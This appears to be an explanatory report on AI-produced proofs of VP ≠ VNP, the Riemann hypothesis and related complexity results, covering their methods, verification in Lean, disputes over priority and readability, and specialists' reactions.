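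The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much flipping it changes the polynomial's value on average. The conjecture is that if the polynomial has degree d and its values vary by a reasonable amount, at least one variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d. The proof shows that the sixth power is roughly enough. This bound does not depend on the number of variables, so even a polynomial in a billion variables must depend noticeably on one of them if its degree is low.

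Aaronson and Ambainis cared about this because of quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm looks up T bits of its input, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in those input bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can then imitate the algorithm by repeatedly finding an influential bit, looking it up, and putting its value into the polynomial, until no influential bit is left. The polynomial is then nearly constant, which gives the answer for most inputs. This procedure looks up a number of bits polynomial in T, so on yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can never save more than a polynomial factor in lookups.

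Some people on social media took this to mean that quantum computing had no future. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of advantage that most specialists had never expected. Shor's factoring algorithm, for instance, relies on data with a repeating pattern, which is far from random.

Aaronson had been surprised not to find the conjecture among OpenAI's October results, because he assumed the company had tried it. If it had, the conjecture was one of the roughly 3,600 failures, and another team proved it within about a month with a different model and specialised software. One model's failure was therefore weak evidence that a problem would stay open for long.

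### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. It is 17.4 million lines of Lean, about a third more than Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and comes with a short explanatory note instead of a full paper. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force.

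OpenAI had released a partial result in October. Its model had proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Before then, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Claude's August result had shown that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½, but it had not limited how far the others could be from that line.

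The difference matters for counting primes. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to n, and if every zero has a real part of at most θ, the error is at most about n^θ. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Apart from smaller factors, the October result limits the error in that estimate to roughly 10²¹, and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly 10¹². Aaronson nevertheless thought the October result had most of the consequences for number theory that people wanted from the full hypothesis.

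At a dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that no one could be sure of such things anymore. He did not know that the proof was about to appear, although the 7/8 result had been public for more than six weeks.

The Riemann proof is the more impressive result, but the October release is better evidence of what AI can do by itself. Alpöge is a research mathematician who had worked with these models on several major problems, and his guidance may have been important. For most of the October results, OpenAI's staff entered only one prompt.

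### The dispute over readability

Almost nobody understood the October proofs when they appeared. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, and she began reading OpenAI's proof on the first evening. In messages that Aaronson published with his account of the release, she compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics and called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper named earlier results without explaining how it could use them despite known obstacles, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what the central construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from statements scattered across the paper.

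She also described the proof's code as "alien craziness", unlike the ones specialists had been using, and thought people had a lot to learn from it. But she still suspected that a more natural proof existed, based on a different code.

Xie's survey supports some of these complaints. Some manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, and several do not cite closely related earlier work. One paper, about the motion of charged particles near the speed of light, uses an idea similar to one by Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning mentions their work six times, but the paper does not cite it. Xie also thinks part of the 9/4 proof is modeled on a 2026 paper by Josh Alman and Baitian Li, which it does not cite. Such omissions make it hard to tell how much the model invented, and readers have little evidence to check because OpenAI published reasoning summaries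 for only ten results.

Fortnow thought that the critics were holding AI to a standard that people had rarely met. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten draft by Johan Håstad, which contained a now famous lemma about logic circuits. When he began to present the proof, his supervisor, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, but Fortnow had none. He understood the lemma only years later, after he and Sophie Laplante had written a different proof. He also gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, one of the most important results in the field. Irit Dinur later found a much simpler proof of that theorem.

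His examples show that a badly written proof can still become useful, but human authors usually publish one difficult paper at a time, and colleagues can ask them what they meant. OpenAI published hundreds at once, and outsiders could not question the model that had written them. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed some of the group's recommendations but rejected that one, saying such tests help it develop tools for scientists. Readers who get stuck can now ask an AI for help, which Fortnow sees as an advantage over 1985. He also thinks Claude writes proofs up better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may be worse at finding them.

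For some of the later results, people produced readable versions quickly. Within days of the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler proof, giving up some of the algorithm's speed for clarity. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. OpenAI also arranged for Ryan Williams to study its proof, along with Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan wrote an exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within days of its announcement. The Riemann hypothesis will probably take much longer. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and he thinks doing that from 17 million lines of Lean will probably take years.

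## The two proofs of 23 November 2026

Anthropic's model proved that every arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c greater than 0 and every sufficiently large n. OpenAI's model proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, so the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits and is not in VP. It is in VNP, so the two classes are different.

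### How fast the bounds grow

Faisal writes Anthropic's bound as n^(c·(log n)^(1/3)), which is equivalent because n = 2^(log n). In this form the exponent grows with n, but extremely slowly. Setting the hidden constant to 1 in both bounds and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the following powers of n at these sizes.

| Power of n | Anthropic's bound reaches it at | OpenAI's bound reaches it at |
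|---|---|---|
| n² | n = 2^8 = 256 | n = 2^16 = 65,536 |
| n³ | n = 2^27, about 134 million | n = 2^81, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| n^10 | n = 2^1000, about 10^301 | n = 2^10,000, about 10^3010 |

If the permanent were in VP, some fixed power of n, such as n^100, would limit the size of its smallest circuits for every n. Anthropic's lower bound passes n^100 at n = 2^1,000,000, and it passes any larger power at some larger n. The bound is therefore superpolynomial, which is enough to prove Valiant's conjecture.

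The theorems give no useful information about any matrix that people could write down. For a 100 × 100 matrix, Anthropic's formula with c = 1 gives a lower bound of about 5,750 operations, but every circuit needs at least 9,999 just to combine the 10,000 entries. Ryser's formula takes about 10³⁴. The true constant may also be far below 1. If c were 1/10, the bound would not pass n² until n = 2^8000, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

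The theorems also leave open whether the permanent takes exponentially many operations. Both are compatible with circuits of size n^(log n). For a matrix with 1,024 rows, such a circuit would use 2^100 operations, compared with about 2^1044 for Ryser's formula, the best known method.

The new theorems also imply that no determinant of polynomial size equals the permanent, which answers Valiant's older question about determinants. A determinant with m rows has a circuit of about m⁴ operations, so if one of polynomial size equalled the permanent, the permanent would have polynomial-size circuits, which the theorems rule out. According to Aaronson, the resulting bound on the number of rows is the same function as Anthropic's bound for circuits, with a different constant. Seven weeks earlier, the record was OpenAI's cubic bound.

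### Characteristic 2

Anthropic called its paper "VP ≠ VNP over every field". The title refers to the two classes, so it is correct even in characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and the permanent is easy because it equals the determinant. According to Faisal, the paper proves the same bound for the Hamilton cycle polynomial over every field, and Valiant had shown that this polynomial is complete for VNP over every field.

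For a 3 × 3 matrix, the permanent is the sum of six products. The Hamilton cycle polynomial includes only two of them, a₁₂a₂₃a₃₁ and a₁₃a₃₂a₂₁, because only these correspond to a single loop through all three points. In characteristic 2, the sum of all six products equals the determinant, so elimination computes it quickly. Elimination does not work for the two products alone, because subtracting one row from another changes their sum.

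The smallest field of characteristic 2 contains only 0 and 1, like the bits in a computer. Even over this field, the theorem does not show that computers need superpolynomial time, because an arithmetic circuit has to produce the polynomial itself, while a program only has to compute its values. For example, x² and x are different polynomials, but they are equal at both 0 and 1.

Characteristic 2 also shows why earlier methods were far from proving VP ≠ VNP. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) uses the work of Limaye and colleagues, which Forbes extended, to show that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth over any field, including fields of characteristic 2, where deeper circuits compute it easily. A proof of VP ≠ VNP therefore had to use some property that also makes a polynomial hard for deep circuits.

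### Circuits that only come close

Both papers also cover circuits that approximate a polynomial without ever computing it exactly. Approximation can be cheaper. One needs three cubes to write x²y as a sum of multiples of cubes of linear expressions, but two are enough to come as close as one likes:

((x + εy)³ − x³) / 3ε = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3.

As ε shrinks towards 0, the last two terms vanish and x²y remains. OpenAI calls circuits that approach a polynomial this way "border circuits". Faisal reports that Anthropic's bound applies to approximating circuits too.

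This extension achieves the first major goal of Geometric Complexity Theory, which was to prove that determinants of polynomial size can neither equal nor approach the permanent. If they could, the polynomial-size circuits for those determinants would approximate the permanent, and the new bounds rule that out. The models proved this without using the theory's methods.

### State sums on networks

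Lance Fortnow and Scott Aaronson published the first outlines of the proofs on 24 November, the day after the release. Aaronson based his on "what little I understand so far". Later that month, Zhou (2026), of Tsinghua University, gave a more technical account in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* and also derived VP ≠ VNP in a different way.

According to Zhou, both companies' proofs use state sums. A state sum is defined on a network of points joined by links, where each link can take a label from 1 to q. Each point has its own table of variables, with one variable for every combination of labels on the links that meet there. A labelling of the whole network picks out one variable from each table, and multiplying these variables gives one product. The state sum is the total of these products over all possible labellings.

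For a triangle, the three tables are q × q matrices A, B and C, and the state sum is

Σ aᵢⱼ bⱼₖ cₖᵢ,

which is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix product ABC. This has q³ terms. A network of 100 points with three links each has 150 links, so even with two labels its state sum has 2^150 terms, about 10⁴⁵. Each term is easy to compute, which puts state sums in VNP. Small circuits for the permanent would give small circuits for every state sum, because the permanent is complete for VNP. To prove the conjecture, it is therefore enough to find state sums that have no small circuits.

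Some state sums are easy to compute despite having many terms. If only two links connect one half of a network to the other, one can compute each half separately for the q² possible settings of those links and then combine the results. The proofs use expanders, which are networks with few links at each point in which any division into two large parts cuts a number of links proportional to the number of points. Computing the parts separately then requires exponentially many settings. This shows only that one method is slow, while a lower bound has to apply to every circuit.

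### The rank argument

A cut through the network also gives a matrix. Each row corresponds to a choice of variables on one side, each column to a choice on the other, and each entry is the coefficient in the state sum for that pair of choices. The rank of this matrix is the smallest number of products that add up to the state sum, where each product has one factor using only variables from the first side and one using only variables from the second. If the cut crosses r links, the rank is q^r.

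Mathematicians can use tools such as rank because the problem is algebraic. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that variables with a wide range of values allow many more mathematical tools than variables that can only be 0 or 1, which is partly why many specialists thought VP versus VNP should come before P versus NP.

But a polynomial can have high rank across a cut and still have a small circuit. Zhou's example takes m pairs of vectors, each with n entries, and multiplies together the dot products of the pairs. With ten pairs of vectors of length ten, this takes 199 operations. Yet the rank is 10¹⁰ across the cut that puts the first vector of every pair on one side and the second vectors on the other. A cut that keeps each pair together has rank 1, and the small circuit relies on this. Zhou therefore notes that a lower bound for state sums has to control different cuts at the same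 time. Expanders are a natural choice, since every balanced cut through them crosses many edges.

### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

The coefficients of a state sum form a tensor, a table of numbers with several indices instead of a matrix's two. In the 1980s Volker Strassen studied when one can convert one tensor into another if many copies of each are available. His answer uses measures that give every tensor a value, rather like prices. The values have to follow a few rules:

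- Combining two tensors multiplies their values, and placing them side by side adds them.
- If one can convert a tensor U into a tensor T, then T's value is not higher than U's.
- A simple reference tensor of size q has the value q.

Strassen called the set of all such measures the asymptotic spectrum. He proved that many copies of U are enough to make equally many copies of T, with negligible overhead, exactly when no measure gives T a higher value than it gives U. He also proved that the rank needed per copy of T, in the long run, equals the highest value that any measure gives T. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) explains that, for matrix multiplication, this turns the search for the most efficient method into a search for the highest value. A single measure that gives a calculation a high value is enough to prove that it requires a lot of computation.

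OpenAI had used the theory in the opposite direction in October. To show that matrix multiplication has an exponent of at most 9/4, its model had to limit every measure.

However, Strassen's measures determine rank. Zhou points out that their maximum does not give circuit size, because circuits can reuse intermediate results. This is presumably why the proof by Anthropic's model needed the variant of the asymptotic spectrum that Fortnow describes on Computational Complexity. The variant splits the proof into two cases, one proved by a rank argument and the other by diagonalization.

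Fortnow does not define the cases, but Strassen's theorem suggests what they are. Either some measure gives the state sums a high value, or none does. In the first case, the measure shows that the sums are hard to compute, which would be where the rank argument is used. In the second, the theorem provides unexpectedly efficient ways to convert one computation into another, which the proof can use to shorten computations. The permanent has no small circuits in either case, so the proof does not need to establish which case is true.

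### Compression and diagonalization

According to Aaronson, both papers end with the same two steps: a "highly nontrivial" compression or shortening of computations, and then a diagonalization. He calls diagonalization the oldest trick in the book. Georg Cantor used it in the 19th century to show that no list can contain all real numbers. Given any list, one can construct a number that differs from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on, so that number is not on the list.

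Similarly, one can construct a polynomial that differs from everything that circuits up to a certain size can compute, but constructing it usually takes far more operations than those circuits have. Suppose a procedure with a million operations yields a polynomial D that no circuit with 1,000 operations can compute. D is then a hard polynomial, and there is no contradiction. But suppose that small circuits for the permanent would make it possible to compress the procedure to 900 operations. A circuit with 900 operations would then compute D, which is impossible, so the permanent cannot have small circuits.

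The actual proofs are much harder than this example. Over the real numbers, for instance, it is impossible to go through all circuits one by one, because their constants can be any real numbers. The compression also has to be strong enough to offset the overhead of the whole construction, and most of the new mathematics is probably in achieving this.

Zhou's own derivation uses state sums on networks with k points, where each table contains at most n variables. If VP equalled VNP, circuits of size (kn)^d could compute all of these sums for some fixed d. For any fixed k, the circuit size needed would then grow no faster than n^d. But Zhou proves that for suitable networks it grows at least about as fast as n^(a√k), for some constant a greater than 0. Once k is large enough, a√k exceeds d, which is a contradiction. If d were 10 and a were 1, for example, networks with more than 100 points would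 be enough.

### The natural-proofs barrier

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why most known lower bounds for logic circuits could not lead to a proof of P ≠ NP. These bounds rest on a property that no function with small circuits has. A large share of all functions usually have this property, and a computer can check for it fairly quickly from a function's table of values. Razborov and Rudich called proofs that use such a property natural. If secure cryptography exists, some functions with small circuits look random to every efficient test. The property in a natural proof would provide an efficient test that tells these functions apart from truly random ones, so no natural proof can exist for strong classes of circuits.

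Rank arguments fit this description well. A random matrix almost always has full rank, and its rank is easy to compute. The barrier's existence is less certain for arithmetic circuits, because nobody has shown that small circuits can produce polynomials that look random enough. But the possibility of a barrier gave researchers reason to doubt that a better rank argument would ever be enough.

A diagonalization constructs one polynomial to differ from those that small circuits compute, so it does not need a property that most polynomials share. Aaronson thinks this should allow both proofs to avoid the barrier. In Anthropic's proof, the rank argument also has to work in only one of the two cases, so it does not have to be a complete lower bound by itself.

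Most simple diagonalizations cannot settle P versus NP, as Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975. They considered computers that can get instant answers to some additional fixed problem. P equals NP for some choices of that problem and not for others, but most simple diagonalizations would work equally well for every choice. A successful proof has to use more specific facts about how computation works. The theory of tensors may supply such facts in the new proofs. Aaronson suspects there is an explanation for how the proofs get around an algebraic version of this obstacle, but on 24 November he did not yet know what it was.

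### Old ideas and new ones

Most of the ingredients had been in print for decades. Strassen published his theory between 1986 and 1991, rank arguments were standard, and Fortnow had written a survey of diagonalization in 2000. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the two companies' repositories, reports that Anthropic's paper has more than 100 references, going back to a 1918 article by Hardy and Ramanujan. They include work by Valiant, Strassen, Raz and Mulmuley, although Fortnow found essentially no algebraic geometry in the proof.

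The published descriptions of OpenAI's paper name fewer sources. They mention state sums on expanders, compression and diagonalization, which Anthropic's paper also uses. They do not mention Strassen's spectrum, although OpenAI's model had already used it for matrix multiplication in October.

The originality therefore seems to lie in combining these ideas. Claude's August result about the zeros of the zeta function also combined known pieces that specialists had never put together. But that argument was short enough to summarise in a paragraph, whereas Anthropic's new paper is 70 pages long and its compression step appears to be substantial new mathematics.

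The methods led to nine more papers, which OpenAI released on 24 November, according to miho's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. One proves that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the upper bound from October cannot be improved. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

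Zhou explains how OpenAI's model obtained the new bound by turning Strassen's measures into geometry. The value of a link in a network becomes the distance between two points in a suitable space. For matrix multiplication, the three points are the ends of three arms of length 1 that meet in the middle. Any two ends are 2 apart, so the three distances add up to 6. A label shared by all three points has a value of 8/3 in this space, and dividing 6 by 8/3 gives the new bound of 9/4. All previously known measures were compatible with an exponent of 2, so the model must have found new ones.

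### How the companies produced the proofs

Both companies published their papers in online code repositories. Anthropic's appeared at 05:43 Beijing time on 24 November, which was still the afternoon of 23 November in California. Its author line reads "Claude · Anthropic", with no person's name. OpenAI's paper lists only the company as its author, and OpenAI attributed the work to an internal model that it did not identify.

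According to 新智元, OpenAI's paper has 30 pages and its Lean proof about 440,000 lines, while Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean proof about 73,000 lines. That is roughly 15,000 lines of code per page for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic. OpenAI's Lean proof may contain more background theorems, or its paper may leave more details to the code, so the difference does not mean that OpenAI's argument is harder.

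Anthropic says that an internal research version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced the Lean proof, and that Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. If this brief account is complete, people contributed no mathematics. They must still have chosen or approved the problem, set up the system and provided the computing power. These contributions can matter a great deal. For example, a better platform for coordinating agents helped Claude complete a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI credited its model but gave no comparable description of what its staff did.

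Neither company disclosed how long its model ran, how much the computing cost, or how many attempts failed. Both had published token counts for earlier results. At public prices, those tokens would cost about $1,600 for the zeta zeros and $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes, a range too wide to indicate what the VP ≠ VNP proofs cost.

The number of failed attempts matters as much as the cost. OpenAI's model had proved its cubic bound for the permanent by early October, so the company had probably tried the full conjecture before. The proof is weaker evidence about what one attempt at another problem would achieve if it took many attempts with several models than if the first serious attempt succeeded. The public record does not show which is closer to the truth.

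More is known about how the proof was checked. Anthropic set up a second program to check the Lean proof again whenever the code changes, and miho reports that three separately implemented checkers accepted the proof. Separate checkers guard against errors in Lean itself because they are unlikely to contain the same flaw. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, points out that Lean has had such a flaw and that code written by AI needs some additional tests.

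The checkers cannot compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. When Anthropic released its proof, only AI readers had made this comparison. In OpenAI's October release, about 38 of 290 Lean files (13%) did not state the theorem in the accompanying paper, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). This is a good reason for people to read the statements. OpenAI's VP ≠ VNP paper also includes a bound for border circuits that its Lean proof does not cover. The Lean proof covers only circuits that compute the permanent exactly, which is enough for Valiant's conjecture.

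### Priority and independence

OpenAI published its proof three hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic. In the repository's record of updates, it stated that it had obtained the result on 6 November, 17 days earlier, but it provided no evidence for this date. It also wrote that it would leave the question of priority to mathematicians. OpenAI could easily have established the date by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the paper on 6 November, which would have revealed nothing about its contents. Nobody outside the companies can tell which model found a proof first.

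OpenAI almost certainly had most of its work ready before Anthropic's paper appeared. Otherwise, it would have had to write 440,000 lines of Lean in less than four hours, or about 116,000 lines an hour. Claude's agents averaged about 49,000 an hour when they formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI might have used more agents or a faster model, but it would also have needed to understand a 70-page paper, find a different argument and write it up. OpenAI's bound is also weaker than Anthropic's, and a model that started from Anthropic's paper would probably have obtained at least the same exponent.

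If OpenAI already had a finished or nearly finished proof, Anthropic's publication gave it a strong reason to release it at once. The four hours between the releases would then be less surprising, because they would reflect how quickly OpenAI reacted to its competitor. The two discoveries may have been weeks apart.

This was the second such coincidence in a month. Both companies had also announced refutations of the exponential-time hypothesis on 26 October, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) recounts. The two coincidences make it more plausible that the companies' models have similar abilities and that both companies work through the same list of famous problems. News of unfinished results travelling between the companies could also explain them. Rumours had prompted OpenAI to attack the Millennium problems in September, and merely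 learning that a problem has become solvable can justify spending much more on it.

Reports differ on how similar the proofs are. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at important steps, and 新智元 describes them as two different routes. These descriptions are compatible if the proofs follow the same plan but carry it out differently, which would also explain their different bounds and lengths. Aaronson is the only specialist among the three, but he had not studied the papers closely. miho calls the proofs independent without giving a reason.

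A more concrete connection is that Anthropic's paper cites a manuscript by OpenAI, so Claude had access to at least one of OpenAI's results when it wrote the paper. The manuscript may well come from the October release, which contained both the cubic bound for the permanent and the 9/4 proof based on Strassen's theory. Those papers had been public for seven weeks when the VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared. If both models built on them, that would explain the similarities without either company having seen the other's unpublished work.

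Neither proof is likely to have been copied from the other, but the two are probably not fully independent. The second proof shows that the success did not depend on one company's model or on a single lucky run. However, OpenAI's October papers may have supplied an important part of the idea, so the second proof does not show that two models could each have found a proof from the older human literature alone.

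### Comparison with the earlier results

According to the companies, people contributed less to the mathematics of VP ≠ VNP than to that of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude for 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November, according to 新智元. OpenAI's October release was also on 6 October. Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted the resulting 17.4 million lines of Lean. Since nobody had yet extracted the main ideas from the code, it is too early to judge how original they are.

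The Navier–Stokes proof has the best record of the effort it took, and the Unique Games proof has the clearest new construction. The reported human role in the VP ≠ VNP proofs was small, but there is very little information about what the work required. They are therefore impressive examples of what AI can prove, but a poor basis for estimating how often it could do the same again or what resources it would need.

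| Result | Human role | Disclosed effort | Lean coverage | Novelty of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic | Help with presentation, according to the company | None | Main theorem, about 73,000 lines | New combination of Strassen's theory, rank and diagonalization |
| VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI | Not described | None | Exact circuits but not border circuits, about 440,000 lines | Similar plan, with a different argument and bound |
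| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Staff chose problems, moved agents and shared ideas between groups | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens, plus 17 hours for Lean | Written after the proof | Extended a human approach by making the outside force smooth |
| Unique Games, OpenAI | A prompt about a different question | Only an average for the whole release, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Full proof and the earlier theorems it needs, 475 files | New kind of table and test, combined with an existing theorem |
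| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude | A research mathematician worked with the model | 41 days | Full proof, 17.4 million lines | Not yet clear |

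## What complexity theorists concluded in the following two weeks

On 24 November 2026, the day after the two releases, Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow each wrote about what the proofs meant for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in their field. Both believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson thought an AI proof of it might come at any time, while Fortnow thought nobody was close to one. Over the next few days AI settled several more old problems, and some mathematicians began discussing what would be left for people to do.

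### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

Aaronson was 97% confident that P ≠ NP until October, when an unexpected algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis and he lowered his figure to 95%. After the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, he raised it to 96%. It is reasonable that the proofs affected him less than the algorithm did, because nearly all theorists already believed VP ≠ VNP, and learning that it was true gave them little new information about P and NP.

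Aaronson's view of when a proof might come changed far more. In an older piece, *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, he declined to give a date. He agreed with the physicist David Deutsch that it makes no sense to put probabilities on an event that depends on knowledge nobody has created yet, and he was unsure how many years it would take, even to within an order of magnitude. On 24 November he wondered whether the proof would come the next day, the next month or in a year, and said that nobody knew. A day later he wrote that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that it was "not far".

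In between, OpenAI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. He had expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. If he ranked the two problems correctly, P versus NP should now be within reach. But he may have overestimated the difficulty of matrix multiplication, which, like the permanent, is a question about arithmetic circuits.

Fortnow first responded on the blog Computational Complexity that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". He wrote that VP ≠ VNP had long been considered a major step towards lower bounds, but that its proof provides no technique for dealing with everything a computer can do. On 3 December, in the blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he said he did not expect to see P versus NP settled in his lifetime, which presumably means the next two or three decades, since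 he was already a graduate student in 1985. He added that he would be happy to be wrong.

Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people in a social network who are all friends with one another. A network with a million members contains about 10¹¹⁸⁵ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them. A proof of P ≠ NP has to show that no fast method exists for problems of this kind, including methods nobody has imagined. For example, a neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The proof would have to show that every possible choice of weights fails, although researchers cannot even explain why neural networks work as well as they do. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon.

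张 cites *New Scientist* for the views of outside experts, who also distinguished the result from the larger problem. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the proofs went far beyond earlier techniques and would be a powerful tool for studying how hard computations are, though it remains to be seen how widely the tool applies. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new methods.

### Whether more research time is enough

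In a comment on Fortnow's second post, a reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon be able to do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months or even days, so Fortnow's confidence amounts to confidence that people would not solve the problem in hundreds of years. He noted that people eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed the question. A few centuries ago, someone could have argued that nobody would ever prove it, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. Patrick was fairly confident only that existing AI would not settle P versus NP.

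His argument assumes that research by many AI agents over a few months can replace research by people over centuries. Fortnow challenges this assumption with his comparison to cavemen. If a proof needs a long series of new theories, each built on the one before, adding workers may not speed up the work much. But AI also seems to get through successive steps quickly. The full proof of VP ≠ VNP came seven weeks after OpenAI's first improvement on the old bound for the permanent, and the October results on matrix multiplication may have contributed to the proof.

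The lack of a technique is also weaker evidence than Fortnow suggests. On 22 November nobody had published a technique for unrestricted arithmetic circuits either, since the best bounds were barely larger than the number of variables. The best bounds for unrestricted logic circuits in 2022 were also small multiples of the input length. A specialist judging by published techniques would therefore have given similar answers for both problems, and would have been badly wrong about arithmetic circuits.

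Fortnow can reply that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP drew on a rich algebra and that logic circuits have nothing comparable. The proofs combine rank, Strassen's theory of tensors and diagonalization, all of which existed by the early 1990s. If P versus NP needs a theory that nobody has begun to build, skill at combining existing theories may not be enough. In the survey of OpenAI's October papers, Xie found no new foundational theory.

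A good test of Fortnow's pessimism would be whether AI can prove the logical counterpart of Valiant's conjecture, a lower bound for counting problems that he describes as a major result in itself. It should be easier to prove than the corresponding claim about NP, partly because counting is so hard. Seinosuke Toda proved that a computer able to evaluate permanents quickly could also quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large collection of classes that begins with P and NP. If AI proved this counterpart soon, Fortnow's main reason for pessimism would be much weaker. If AI kept solving algebraic problems but made no progress on logic circuits, his view would become more plausible over time.

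People outside the companies are already trying to prove P ≠ NP with AI. In a comment on Aaronson's post of 24 November, the mathematician Pace Nielsen pointed to a website where members of the public contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof.

### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), William Gasarch set out what OpenAI had proved about matrix multiplication. The result applies to arithmetic circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide over any field. Every such circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices has at least n^2.25/2 gates that multiply or divide, however many additions and subtractions it uses. For n = 1,000, the bound is about 2.8 million, while the method taught in schools uses a billion multiplications. The matching upper bound from October originally covered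 only complex numbers, but someone soon extended it to all fields.

The theorem does not apply to logic circuits, so a program that works on the digits of the matrix entries might still be faster. Gasarch reports that most people expect the same bound to hold for logic circuits but expect no proof of it for a long time, though he jokes that one could come in 35 days.

In October he had written about when it is plausible that a known method is the best possible. He thought the exponent 2.37117, which Google DeepMind had reached in August, was too ugly to be the final answer, but that 2.25 was pretty enough. He then expected that either somebody would lower the number again, or nobody would for a long time, which in 2026 might mean 23 or 35 days, and he would start to believe that 2.25 was optimal. It "never occurred to me", he admits, that anyone would prove it optimal.

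Gasarch compares this to the ancient problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. For a long time people were sure that it was impossible but had no idea what a proof of impossibility would look like. His own case was less extreme, because proving lower bounds is part of a complexity theorist's job. It still suggests that an expert's forecast can fail because the expert never considered the right answer, and adjusting the probabilities of the other answers would not have fixed that.

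The result also contradicted the common belief that the exponent was 2. Aaronson recalls that colleagues often told him this with great confidence. He had been sceptical, but only because he knew of no strong argument for it.

OpenAI released a second pair of matching bounds the same evening, for the discrete Fourier transform. This calculation splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies, and computers perform it constantly. Since the 1960s the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform, which takes on the order of N·log N steps for N measurements. In October OpenAI's model had reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to a number just below it. The new papers reduce it to ½ and show that no further reduction is possible for circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. For a million measurements, log N is about 20 and its square root is about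 4.5, but the actual saving depends on constants and smaller factors that the theorem does not determine.

In 2003, Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed that if the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits, a computer can test without random numbers whether an arithmetic circuit computes a polynomial that is always zero. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP establish that condition. The computer replaces the random inputs of the usual quick test with a limited set of specially constructed ones, and the answer is certain. For circuits of size n and polynomial degree, this takes less than 2^(n^ε) steps for any positive ε and large enough n, which is far slower than the random test but much faster than trying exponentially many inputs.

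### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

In the same week, OpenAI's model solved what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Both concern linear programming, which means making a total as large or small as possible within a list of limits. A factory might want the most profitable mix of products, given its supply of labour and materials. If there are d quantities to choose, the limits cut out a flat-sided shape in d-dimensional space, called a polyhedron, and a best solution lies at one of its corners.

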